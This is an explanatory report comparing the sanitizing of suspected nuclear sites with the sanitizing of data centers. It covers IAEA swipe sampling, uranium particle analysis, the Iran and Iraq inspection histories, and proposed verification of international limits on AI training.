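# Sanitizing a suspected data center compared with sanitizing a suspected nuclear site

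## What sanitizing a site means and what inspectors look for

Sanitizing a site means removing or altering objects, traces or records there so that inspectors cannot establish what people did in it. States have done this to suspected nuclear sites for decades, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material under agreements with states, has had to learn what such clean-ups miss. Suspected data centers are a newer problem. If governments ever agree to forbid some kinds of AI development, anyone who breaks the rule will want to hide it, and their methods may be quite different from those used at nuclear sites.

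Iran razed a research site at Lavizan-Shian, in Tehran, before IAEA inspectors came to take samples there in 2004. The demolition took crews and trucks, and satellites could see the work. In a hypothetical data center case, an operator has trained a model that an agreement forbids, and learns one evening that inspectors will arrive the next day. A few engineers delete the files overnight, and in the morning the building and the machines look the same as they did the day before.

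Handling uranium releases particles so small that a cleaner can easily miss them, and a single particle can show that someone processed uranium. It is much less clear whether computing leaves evidence that is as hard to remove.

### Objects, traces and records

Objects such as centrifuges, furnaces and racks of chips are hard to remove because the operator needs vehicles, somewhere to put the equipment and people who will keep quiet. Even after the equipment is gone, inspectors may ask why a heavy power line feeds an empty room.

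A trace is a physical or digital remnant of a past activity, such as dust in a ventilation duct or a fragment of a deleted file on a drive. Operators try to remove traces by washing, repainting, scraping away soil or overwriting storage. They know where equipment such as a centrifuge is, but they have to guess where the traces are, and they will miss any in places they don't think to clean.

Records, such as logbooks, invoices and system logs, differ from traces because people or software keep them on purpose. An operator can quickly burn or delete records, or falsify them, which may arouse less suspicion than a missing file. Either method can fail if inspectors obtain copies of the originals. Iran kept documents about its past nuclear weapons program, and in 2018 Israel stole them and passed them to the IAEA. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear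 Activities*, the agency's second investigation of Iran began after that theft.

These three jobs are separate at a nuclear site, where burning the logbooks does not remove the dust, but they overlap in a data center. A storage drive is itself an object, and it holds both logs and remnants of deleted files, so shredding it does all three jobs for that drive. The file that contains the finished model is the hardest to classify. It is the product of the work, as a batch of enriched uranium is, but it may be on the same disk as the logs, and the same command can delete both.

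The definition of sanitizing also depends on purpose. Decommissioning crews scrub old laboratories, and companies wipe drives before selling them, with nothing to hide. An inspector who finds that a room has been cleaned does not yet know whether the cleaning was meant to hide something.

### What nuclear inspectors look for

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different masses. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, the IAEA classifies uranium at 20 percent or more as highly enriched, and weapons designers generally want around 90 percent. The leftover material, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, is called depleted uranium.

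Inspectors also use two scarcer isotopes, uranium-234 and uranium-236. Uranium-236 is almost absent in nature and forms when uranium-235 captures neutrons in a reactor. A laboratory can use the proportions of these two isotopes, uranium-235 and uranium-238, known as the sample's isotopic signature, to tell whether the uranium has been enriched or used in a reactor.

Unenriched uranium can still be evidence. Processing turns ore into compounds and metal that do not occur in nature, so a particle with that chemistry or form is anthropogenic, or human-made, even if its isotopic mix is natural.

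The IAEA's right to look for such material comes from treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. Each state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration by auditing records, measuring the material and installing seals and cameras. Most of this work happens at declared sites.

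Undeclared sites are harder to inspect. The agency can ask for a special inspection, but it has hardly ever done so. Where a state has also accepted an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement with wider access, inspectors can ask to visit other locations and take environmental samples. They usually wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, a method called swipe sampling, and laboratories analyze the dust for uranium, plutonium and their isotopes. Inspectors cannot enter any of these sites unless the host state lets them in.

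A particle on a cloth matters so much because of the duty to declare nuclear material and activities. The investigation that began in 2018 concerns whether Iran failed to report material and activities from before 2003. Inspectors visited three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020, and the Arms Control Association reports that the samples pointed to processed uranium at all three. Iran had to explain uranium at a place it had never reported, whether or not the agency could show that anyone had built part of a bomb.

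The IAEA's earlier Iran investigation, which ended in 2015, shows that inspectors' work is much harder when there is no material to find. The investigation covered weapons research, and one of its twelve topics was computer modeling of a nuclear explosive. Iran replied that its modeling served conventional military purposes and was no concern of the IAEA. The agency acknowledged that such modeling has conventional uses and that the calculations were incomplete and fragmented, but still concluded that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device between 2005 and 2009. Inspectors at a data center would face two of the same difficulties, because a calculation leaves nothing for a cotton cloth to pick up and the same calculation can have an innocent use.

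### What inspectors would look for in a data center

In an AI data center, most of the arithmetic happens on AI accelerators, which are chips such as data-center GPUs. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that typically start out close to random. The accelerators pass a batch of data through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this with the next batch.

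Training software regularly saves checkpoints so that a long run can restart after a fault. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, often with other training state. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. The same accelerators can do both training and inference, so a hall full of them does not show whether anyone has trained a model there.

A data center's product is also easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and the operator can copy it elsewhere and delete the original. An operator hiding highly enriched uranium has to move the material itself, and the IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

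Whether a training run is forbidden will depend on rules that do not exist yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs. Inspectors enforcing such a cap would mainly want to know how much computation the chips did. Other rules would depend on what the model can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of mandatory tests of how far a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. They think much of the verification problem is the same under any rule, because inspectors have to identify which models, data and code the operator used.

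Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used for several months, and they divide the inspectors' task much as nuclear safeguards do. For declared uses, inspectors must confirm that a model came from the computation the operator claims and that it has the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, they must confirm that all the computing in known data centers is accounted for and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. The engineers who deleted their files overnight were trying to stop inspectors from accounting for the computing in a known data center. An operator who empties a secret data center has more to remove, because the chips themselves are incriminating.

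The same paper describes six layers of verification that states could build. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The technical layers have to be in place before the offense, since a tap cannot record traffic from before it was installed. None of the six is chiefly a search for residue, such as the uranium that inspectors might find by wiping a shelf years later.

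### Where inspection stands in late 2026

Nuclear inspection is backed by treaties and a standing inspectorate with its own laboratories. No international body inspects data centers for forbidden training, though there is some support for creating one. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States abstained, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026). In November President Trump rejected global AI regulation while President Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

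The published terms of the US-China dialogue on AI, which the two governments announced in September 2026, do not include inspections. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cover an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. Neither side has made public any inspection terms from the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) found only one line on AI safety in China's official account and a remark from Trump about "joint guardrails", without details.

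Even two willing governments would have trouble starting verification right away. In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that many of the technologies they describe did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. They expected the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research made substantial progress, but thought the layers that rely on people could give some assurance sooner. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026), written by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research and testing.

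### Five tests of a trace

To compare a speck of uranium with a remnant of computing, this report uses the same five questions for any trace. The questions were written for this report and do not come from any treaty or inspection manual.

1. Does the operator leave it involuntarily? Boots leave prints in fresh snow whether or not the walker wants them to. A visitors' book lists only the people who chose to sign, under whatever names they chose.
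2. Does it survive cleaning? Glitter from a child's party turns up in the carpet months later, in spite of the vacuum cleaner. Chalk comes off a blackboard with one wipe.
3. Does it identify the activity? A warm oven shows that somebody has been cooking, and it takes crumbs to show that they baked a cake. For inspectors the distinction that counts is between what the rules forbid and what they allow, and the two can be very similar.
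4. Does it point to one place and time? A store receipt usually carries the address and the minute of the sale. The coins that came back as change could be from anywhere.
5. Can inspectors read it without the host's help? Anyone can read a thermometer through a window. A locked phone may hold far more, but its owner has to unlock it, and may first decide what will be on it.

A trace left in snow disappears when the snow melts, and a host who is worried enough can burn a carpet to destroy the traces in it. How well a trace survives depends on how much time and money the cleaner has, and on whether the cleaner knows the trace exists.

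The tests also matter for different inferences. If an operator can't avoid leaving a trace and can't remove it, a site without that trace probably never hosted the activity. If the trace is easy to remove, its absence shows very little. What inspectors can conclude from finding a trace depends more on how specific it is. Sand in a shoe, for example, is good evidence that someone went to a beach but poor evidence of which beach or when. Failing a single test can also ruin an otherwise excellent trace. A complete, dated log of every computation in a building would be better evidence than any dust particle, unless only the host holds the key to it.

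## Why uranium particles survive cleaning and what their isotopes show

A uranium particle does well on most, though not all, of the five tests, partly because of the physics of uranium and partly because a laboratory needs so little of it. Both reasons are easiest to see by following one cotton cloth from the site to the instrument that analyzes it.

### From the site to the laboratory

Inspectors collect dust on cloths 10 centimeters square, which they carry in a sealed kit. *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016) lists the kit's contents as two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cloths and zip bags. Inspectors wipe equipment and horizontal surfaces, where dust settles, and use several cloths at each spot so that more than one laboratory can measure the same dust.

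The method is so sensitive that one stray speck could ruin a case. Staff at the IAEA's clean laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, therefore assemble the kits in filtered air and check that the cloths carry no uranium or plutonium. Inspectors then keep the kits and the finished samples in their custody to prevent accidental contamination and tampering, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002).

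When a used cloth comes back to Seibersdorf, staff first measure its gamma rays through the closed bag. X-ray fluorescence, in which X-rays make each element emit X-rays at its own energies, can detect less than a microgram of uranium. Staff use the screening results to decide how to handle the sample safely and which analyses to order. They also replace the label with a code so that the analysts don't know which country or building the dust came from.

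Seibersdorf can analyze at most a fifth of the cloths, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). The rest go to a network of 25 qualified laboratories. The IAEA mixes in decoy cloths, some blank and some with a known amount of uranium, to catch laboratories that find uranium where there is none or miss it where there is some.

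Analyzing the samples is slow. Inspectors collected about 600 samples a year by 2024, twice as many as a decade earlier, and Balsley and colleagues found that the average processing time was one month longer than in 2019. They blame the queue at the partner laboratories, and a new laboratory needs two to five years to qualify. Boyer, Anheier and colleagues (2013) had already complained in *Incorporation of New, Automated Environmental Sampling Systems into Safeguards Approaches* that results arrived after many months. The IAEA's goal was to detect undeclared production of highly enriched uranium at a centrifuge plant within one month. The wait matters much less at a razed or abandoned site, because the uranium will still be there.

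### Bulk analysis and particle analysis

A laboratory can measure everything on the cloth at once or look at the particles one by one.

In bulk analysis, technicians burn the cloth to ash, dissolve it, add a known amount of a separate isotope for reference, and measure the uranium and plutonium in the solution. This gives the total amount and the average isotopic mix, and it works on less than a nanogram (a billionth of a gram). Its weakness is that the average can hide a particle of enriched uranium. Soil often contains around one part per million of natural uranium, so a milligram of ordinary dust holds about a nanogram. If the same cloth also picks up a single particle with 5 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of uranium enriched to 90 percent, the average rises from 0.7 percent uranium-235 to about 1.2 percent. The sample then looks like slightly enriched uranium, although it contains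 none.

Particle analysis would find the one grain enriched to 90 percent. According to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*, laboratories always perform this analysis, often with bulk analysis of another cloth in parallel. Finding the grain is the difficult part, and laboratories have two established ways to do it.

Fission-track thermal ionization mass spectrometry relies on uranium-235 splitting when it absorbs a slow neutron. Analysts place the particles against a plastic film and expose them to neutrons in a reactor. The fragments of each split nucleus leave a tiny track in the film. A chemical bath widens the tracks until they show under a microscope, clustered where the particle lay. Particles rich in uranium-235 make more tracks, and these appear sooner in the bath. *Selective Detection of Ultra-Fine Particles Containing Highly Enriched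 Uranium* (JAEA R&D Review, 2008) reports that 60 minutes in the bath reveals mainly particles enriched above 25 percent, and 100 minutes those above 10 percent. A small, highly enriched particle can leave as many tracks as a large, barely enriched one, so analysts also compare particle sizes.

They then lift the chosen particle onto a metal filament and heat it until uranium leaves the surface as ions, or charged atoms, which a magnet sorts by mass. The Japanese team could measure particles less than a micrometer across, containing about 4 picograms of uranium. The drawback is that analysts must move each particle by hand. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory told Chasse (2025), in *High-Throughput Isotopic Analysis of Uranium Particles*, that when a cloth holds thousands of particles, analysts often measure only a fraction of them.

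Large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometry can find and measure uranium particles without a reactor. Analysts use suction to move the dust from the cloth onto a small disk, put the disk in a vacuum and sweep a beam of oxygen ions across it. The beam knocks atoms off the surface, some of them as ions, and a large magnet separates these by mass. On the first pass, the software maps every spot that gives off uranium, perhaps a few particles among millions of ordinary dust grains, and estimates how enriched each one is. On the second pass, the operator narrows the beam onto one particle at a time and counts all the uranium isotopes at once. Each measurement took about twelve minutes in *Multiple ion counting measurement strategies by SIMS* (Hedberg, Peres and colleagues, 2015), which notes that a particle usually provides less than one picogram of uranium. The European Commission's Joint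 Research Centre can do both passes within 24 hours, according to its *Environmental sample analysis*, and its instrument in Karlsruhe handles about 100 samples a year.

So the measurement itself takes a day, but the whole process takes months. Recent work tries to get more out of each instrument by letting it run unattended. One obstacle is that the beam may hit two neighboring particles at once and give a mixed result that matches neither. *Accurate automatic analysis of individual uranium particles* (Tomita, Tomita and colleagues, 2025) reports how often this happened with test samples of known composition. Mixing spoiled 22.5 percent of the results when an operator ran the instrument by hand, and 57.5 percent with the older automatic routine. The researchers then used a micromanipulator under an electron microscope to pick out the particles before measuring them. This let the instrument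 measure 40 particles overnight, and every result matched the known value.

For speed, the Oak Ridge group feeds particles through a hot plasma into a mass spectrometer that measures thousands of them in minutes. The scientists told Chasse that the method can reliably distinguish two kinds of uranium when their ratios of uranium-235 to uranium-238 differ by around a factor of ten. They see it as a quick way to choose which samples to analyze with slower instruments.

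### Why a cleaner misses some of it

Boyer and colleagues explain that swipe sampling works because every nuclear process, however leak-tight, releases a little of its material. Powder escapes when someone opens a container. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, reacts with moisture if it leaks and leaves a fine solid. Metal shavings can catch fire and turn into oxide dust.

The relevant uranium particles are often about a micrometer across, roughly a hundredth of the width of a hair. They settle in cracks, screw threads and ventilation ducts, and mopping may push them into other cracks. Cleaners cannot see them, and a Geiger counter would not help, since their radioactivity is undetectable according to the Joint Research Centre. To check whether the cleaning had worked, a state would have to swipe its own building and analyze the samples with its own mass spectrometer, and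 the results would cover only the places it had swiped.

Waiting for the uranium to decay does not help either. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) gives half-lives (the time in which half of an isotope decays) of 4.5 billion years for uranium-238, 700 million for uranium-235 and 250,000 for uranium-234. Even uranium-234 loses less than one atom in ten thousand over 30 years.

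A particle could still dissolve or wash away, at a rate that depends on its chemistry. The best outdoor evidence comes from Colonie, New York, where a factory made munitions and other goods from depleted uranium and burned the scrap in a furnace. Lloyd, Chenery and Parrish (2009), in *The distribution of depleted uranium contamination in Colonie, NY, USA*, sampled the soil there in 2006 and 2007, more than 20 years after the factory closed, and found that it still contained uranium oxide particles. Five kilometers away, depleted uranium made up at least a third of the uranium in one topsoil sample. Exposed uranium metal corrodes into soluble compounds, but oxides like those the furnace emitted react very slowly, partly because their surface layer protects them.

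Colonie's clean-up was also expensive. Lloyd and colleagues give a reported cost of $190 million, and contractors dug out 135,000 cubic yards of contaminated soil at the main site and nearby properties, according to the Department of Energy's *Colonie, New York, Site Fact Sheet* (2025). Researchers nevertheless found depleted uranium in the dust of nearby homes, according to a University at Albany release (2007).

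This is weaker evidence about deliberate concealment than it looks. The contractors were working to a safety limit, about a hundred times the natural level of uranium in that soil, and had no reason to remove every particle. The factory had also emitted nearly five tonnes of uranium, far more than a small secret laboratory would handle. Specialists also think cleaning can help conceal activity. Boyer and colleagues wanted to collect particles directly from the air of enrichment plants partly because an operator can decontaminate surfaces before inspectors wipe them, and because plant ventilation can filter out particles that enter the ducts.

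### Counting atoms in one particle

Some arithmetic shows how much information a single grain can hold. Take a sphere of uranium dioxide one micrometer across.

- Its volume is about half a cubic micrometer. At a density of 11 grams per cubic centimeter it weighs 5.7 picograms, of which about 5 picograms is uranium.
- That is about 13 billion atoms. Simons and Fassett (2017), in *Measurement of uranium-236 in particles by secondary ion mass spectrometry*, use a slightly smaller sphere, 0.9 micrometers across, and get 10 billion.
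- If the uranium is natural, about two of the uranium-238 atoms decay in a year. The uranium-234, though there are only some 700,000 atoms of it, adds about two more. The uranium-235 adds almost nothing. That makes four decays a year, or one in roughly 90 days.

A perfect radiation detector would most likely record no decays from this particle in a week. A particle enriched to 90 percent is more radioactive, because enrichment also concentrates uranium-234, but it still produces only about one decay a day.

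Laboratories therefore count the atoms rather than measure their radiation. Simons and Fassett assume that the instrument detects one uranium atom in every hundred it uses up, and *Improved isotopic SIMS measurements of uranium particles* (2009) reports a measured yield of 1.2 percent. At one percent, the sphere gives about 130 million countable ions, and some 900,000 of these are uranium-235 even if the uranium is natural. A count of 900,000 has a statistical error of about 0.1 percent. In practice analysts count fewer ions, because they rarely consume a whole particle of this size.

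Cleaning is hard to finish because a small amount of uranium can form so many particles. One gram of uranium dioxide, a piece smaller than a pea, would make about 170 billion of these spheres. A clean-up that removed 99.9999 percent of them would still leave about 170,000.

Nearly all of the material stays in the containers and equipment, which the operator takes away. If only a milligram escaped as particles of this size, there would be 170 million of them, and the same clean-up would leave about 170 in the entire building. Inspectors who wipe a few dozen patches, each 10 centimeters square, could easily miss every one. It is almost impossible to remove every particle where people have handled kilograms, but if they carefully handled only a few grams, finding a particle depends largely on luck and on where the inspectors wipe.

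### What the ratios show

Inspectors can also learn from which enrichment levels turn up together. Enrichment leaves depleted uranium behind, so if they find highly enriched particles but no depleted ones, they have some reason to suspect that the uranium was enriched elsewhere.

In ore, only about one uranium atom in ten billion is uranium-236, far below what the instruments can detect. Any measurable amount in a particle therefore means that at least some of the uranium it came from has been in a reactor. Highly enriched uranium made from recycled reactor fuel typically contains more than 0.1 percent uranium-236.

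Uranium-236 is hard to measure in a particle because an atom of uranium-235 that picks up a hydrogen atom in the instrument has almost exactly the same mass. Analysts measure how often uranium-238 picks up hydrogen, assume that uranium-235 does so equally often, and subtract accordingly. The more uranium-235 there is, the more uncertainty the subtraction adds. Simons and Fassett calculate that, for a 93 percent enriched particle of 10 billion atoms, the smallest detectable share of uranium-236 is between 0.002 and 0.007 percent under typical conditions. That is ample for recognizing recycled fuel, but not enough to prove that a highly enriched particle never had any contact with recycled material. The IAEA has had its own large-geometry instrument since 2010. *Application of LG-SIMS to Uranium Particles Analysis for IAEA Safeguards* (Poths, Sangely and Siegmund, 2014) reports that the instrument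 made measurements of uranium-234 and uranium-236 more precise and rare particles easier to find.

The chemical form of uranium can be as informative as its isotopes. Iran had repeatedly denied testing certain steps of uranium conversion, including making uranium tetrafluoride, even at laboratory scale. Inspectors then found signs of depleted uranium tetrafluoride in waste at a Tehran laboratory. In August 2003, Iran acknowledged making the compound there in the 1990s from depleted uranium it had earlier declared lost during processing.

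Inspectors would also like to know when the uranium was last purified. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230, so they can estimate this date from the thorium in a particle. Varga, Nicholl and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement of the 231Pa/235U ratio for the age determination of uranium materials*, describe a similar method based on uranium-235 and protactinium-231. Both methods are accurate only if the purification removed all the thorium or protactinium, because any leftover makes the material look older than it is.

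A uranium particle contains very little thorium to count. *IRMM-1000a and IRMM-1000b* describes a test in which 11 laboratories dated a European reference uranium using samples of 20 or 50 milligrams. Even the smaller sample contains about four billion times as much uranium as a one-micrometer sphere. If the sphere is 90 percent enriched and 20 years old, it contains roughly 6,000 atoms of thorium-230, and at one percent efficiency the analyst counts about 60 of them. A natural uranium sphere of the same age contains only about 40 thorium atoms, so the expected count is less than one.

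In *Advances in Age-Dating of Individual Uranium Particles*, Szakal, Simons and colleagues nevertheless dated single particles between 0.6 and 6.8 micrometers across, from materials 15 to 60 years old. They calculated a range of possible ages even when they detected no thorium, and where several particles had identical isotopes, they pooled the counts as if measuring one larger grain. The method works best for old, large and highly enriched particles, and it will often give a wide range of years.

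### Kalaye and Natanz: whose uranium?

Iran's centrifuge program was a hard test of the method. In the 1990s Iranian engineers began working on centrifuges, spinning machines that enrich uranium gas, at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. In early 2003 Iran said it had used no nuclear material there. It refused to let inspectors take samples, moved the equipment to another company's premises and renovated one of the buildings.

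Inspectors finally took swipe samples from the Kalaye workshop in August 2003. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2004), they found enriched uranium despite the renovation, including types that were not in Iran's declared inventory. In October 2003, Iran conceded that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop.

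The renovation still hindered the agency, which complained that it had never seen the equipment in place or sampled around it, and that this made it harder to determine what had happened there.

Iran said that the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts it bought through a clandestine supply network, and that its own centrifuges had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent. The IAEA took about 300 samples at Kalaye, at the enrichment site at Natanz and at other places where Iran had made or stored parts, and much of what it found fitted this account. Samples from the imported parts and the Kalaye workshop showed enrichment up to about 70 percent but practically no depleted uranium. Enrichment produces depleted uranium, so its near absence suggested that the particles had come in on used equipment. At the Natanz pilot plant, inspectors found particles enriched to about 54 percent in a sample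 taken from chemical traps before the plant had started up.

The IAEA's September 2004 report under the same title listed three other results that were hard to explain. Parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. The contamination at the Natanz pilot plant differed from that at Kalaye. Particles enriched to about 36 percent uranium-235 were found in only a few places, with unusually large numbers at Kalaye, mostly in one room.

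By November the agency had a possible explanation for the first puzzle. The Iranian parts might never have been in an enrichment process, and could have picked up their uranium from quality-control equipment that workers also used on the imported parts. Balancing machines that Iran had moved from Kalaye to another company did carry the 36 percent particles. Because of this kind of cross-contamination, finding a particle on a part does not prove that the part was used to enrich uranium.

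The IAEA's view changed as the data came in. It had earlier reported that some of the highly enriched particles probably did not come from imported parts, as the Arms Control Association noted at the time. In September 2004 the agency said it was plausible that the highly enriched uranium found at Kalaye and Natanz had not been enriched there, and in November it wrote that the sampling "tends, on balance, to support" Iran's account of much of the contamination. It did not rule out other explanations, including secret enrichment and undeclared uranium imports.

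The IAEA could not decide between these using further evidence from the Iranian sites. It needed samples from the places the parts had passed through, so in January 2005 an IAEA team went back to locations in another country where Iran said the parts had been stored. A year later the IAEA (2006) was still investigating the source of the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones.

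The particles showed that enriched uranium had been on those surfaces, but not who had enriched it. Iran's first story about Kalaye was false, since Iran had run uranium gas through centrifuges there. But the most alarming particles, those of highly enriched uranium, probably did not come from that work, so an inspector who concluded from them that the workshop had made highly enriched uranium would probably have been wrong.

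Small anomalies can also turn up at a declared plant. The IAEA (2010) reported a few particles enriched to between 5.0 and 7.1 percent at the main Natanz plant, above the level Iran had stated in its design information. Iran offered a possible explanation, which the agency judged "not inconsistent" with its findings.

### When the cloth comes back clean

A negative result is harder to interpret. Iran admitted that it had used two mass spectrometers at Karaj, west of Tehran, to measure uranium samples for its laser enrichment program, and it gave the IAEA a list of the samples. Inspectors swiped the instruments but found no uranium particles. The quantities were presumably tiny, and by the arithmetic above, inspectors may miss everything in such cases.

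The spiked cloths used as blind controls test whether a laboratory overlooks uranium that is on a cloth, but they do not measure how often inspectors wipe the wrong surfaces. A clean result is therefore most informative when the suspected work involved large amounts of powder or gas and inspectors took many samples, including from the ducts and drains as well as the floor.

### The particle on the five tests

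1. **Does the operator leave it involuntarily?** Yes, wherever people process uranium in quantity. Weapons work without uranium, such as the computer modeling of a nuclear explosive, leaves no particle to find.
2. **Does it survive cleaning?** Usually. Decay and weather hardly touch the oxides, and the cleaner cannot check the result without a laboratory. The less uranium people handled, the better the cleaner's chances.
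3. **Does it identify the activity?** In large part. The isotopes separate natural, depleted and enriched uranium and can reveal time in a reactor. They do not distinguish a workshop that enriched uranium from one that bought contaminated parts.
4. **Does it point to one place and time?** This is its worst result. Particles travel on machines, tools and probably shoes, and the thorium clock gives the date of the last purification, which may have happened in another country years before the particle arrived.
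5. **Can inspectors read it without the host's help?** Yes, once they have the cloth. The host cannot alter the isotopes or withhold a password, and several laboratories abroad can repeat the measurement. But the host decides when the inspectors get through the door, and tracing a particle to its source may take the cooperation of a third country.

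## Iraq in 1991: equipment moved, buried and melted down

The IAEA first used swipes to look for a secret nuclear program in 1991, in Iraq. Iraqi officials were more worried about much larger evidence, such as machines whose magnets weighed more than 50 tons each. To hide it, their crews spent months trucking equipment around the country, burying it in the desert and knocking down the buildings where it had stood.

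Iraq had just lost the Gulf War, so the inspectors had far stronger rights than usual. Resolution 687, which the UN Security Council adopted on April 3, required Iraq to declare any material and equipment it could use to make nuclear weapons. IAEA teams could also enter sites that Iraq had not declared. A new UN Special Commission chose these sites, partly using intelligence from governments.

### Why a calutron is hard to hide

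The machines were calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with a magnetic field. American physicists used them at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium for the first atomic bombs and later abandoned them for another method.

Operators load uranium tetrachloride into an ion source, which gives the uranium atoms an electric charge. A high voltage accelerates these ions into a vacuum chamber between the poles of a magnet, and the magnetic field bends their path into an arc. Uranium-238 is heavier than uranium-235, so its arc is wider, and graphite pockets at the far end catch the two isotopes separately. Workers then have to open the machine and recover the uranium from the graphite with acid.

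The magnet has to be big because the isotopes are so similar. Their masses differ by 1.3 percent, but the radius of the arc grows only with the square root of the mass, so the two radii differ by about 0.6 percent. In Iraq's large calutrons, where the radius was 1.2 meters, the isotopes would land only about 15 millimeters apart after half a circle. In a smaller machine they would land even closer together. The field also has to fill the whole space in which the ions turn. One Iraqi magnet was about 5.5 meters across with its coil, according to Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, in their 1992 article *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*.

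Calutrons are also slow. Iraq designed its ion source for a beam of 150 milliamperes, which carries about 32 grams of uranium a day when running continuously. Only about a quarter of a gram of that is uranium-235, so a bomb program needs dozens of machines and a great deal of electricity.

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began developing calutrons at Tuwaitha, its declared research center near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors went there twice a year but saw only a few of the buildings. Iraq then built a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, north of the capital, whose main hall had room for 70 large calutrons. It built a copy at Ash Sharqat, which it described to the United Nations as a replacement site. Iraq centered its work on the bomb itself at Al Atheer. According to the IAEA's *Informe de la cuarta inspección efectuada por el OIEA en el Iraq* (1991), eight calutrons were running at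 Tarmiya when the bombing began in January 1991, and workers were installing 17 more. Davis and Kay estimated that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year.

Foreign intelligence agencies had not considered calutrons and suspected that Tarmiya made centrifuges or missiles. Early in the war, an American plane that had been diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building. Hundreds of people then started carrying equipment out. This convinced the Americans that the building mattered, and they returned with large air raids.

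### May: stripped buildings

On April 18 Iraq declared that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons. On April 27 it admitted to some material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about, but it still said nothing about enriching uranium.

The first inspectors arrived in mid-May. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) says that bombs had wrecked most of the important buildings at Tuwaitha and that Iraqi crews had cleared away much of what was left. At Building 80, which Iraq said was for plasma physics and similar research, the crews had even removed a thick reinforced concrete floor, but they had left two magnets on a heap of rubble. The building also had a 7.4-megawatt electricity supply, far too large for its declared purpose.

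Thorne (1992), who later led one of the inspection teams, reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that inspectors noticed burned records and rubble brought in from elsewhere to cover the ground. The inspectors took swipes and other samples, but the IAEA warned that so much damage and clearing would make the analysis very difficult, and that some results might never be conclusive.

Iraq said it had been making transformers at Tarmiya. The inspectors who went there thought it was a chemical plant with no nuclear purpose, as their chief, Demetrius Perricos, recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. But they took many photographs, and back in Vienna a veteran of the wartime American program sorted these into two piles. One showed a large hall for enriching uranium to about 5 percent and the other a smaller hall for enriching it further, the same arrangement as at Oak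 Ridge.

Two other sources supported this. During the first inspection, a man who said he was an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project fled Iraq. As soon as the inspectors left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs they had buried outside Tuwaitha.

### June: the convoy at Fallujah

When the second team reached Tuwaitha in late June, Building 80 and its chemistry counterpart, Building 85, were gone. Crews had leveled both sites with what the IAEA called inexplicable care.

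Just outside the main site, at Al Hamath, the team found two tall halls that the war had not damaged. Iraqi workers had emptied them and cut out parts of the concrete floor. An Iraqi officer said the halls were for repairing trucks, and officials later said they were a machine shop. Neither use accounted for the cooling system or the power supply of more than a megawatt. One of the overhead cranes was also strongly magnetized, and the inspectors concluded that Iraq had tested large magnets there and then removed them.

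Iraq was moving the discs from place to place. On June 23 guards kept inspectors out of an army compound at Abu Ghraib. The inspectors photographed crates through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up inside. When Iraq let them in on June 26, the compound was empty. The UN Security Council's *Provisional verbatim record of the two thousand nine hundred and ninety-fifth meeting* (1991) records the French delegate's complaint that evening that Iraq had gained four days to eliminate possible traces.

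Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of each earlier visit, but on June 28 the team appeared unannounced at a military transport compound near Fallujah. Guards refused to let the inspectors in, but some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Two inspectors raced 30 kilometers around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. The trucks had left in such a hurry that much of the load was uncovered. Iraqi security men fired shots, then stopped and searched the photographers, who kept the film.

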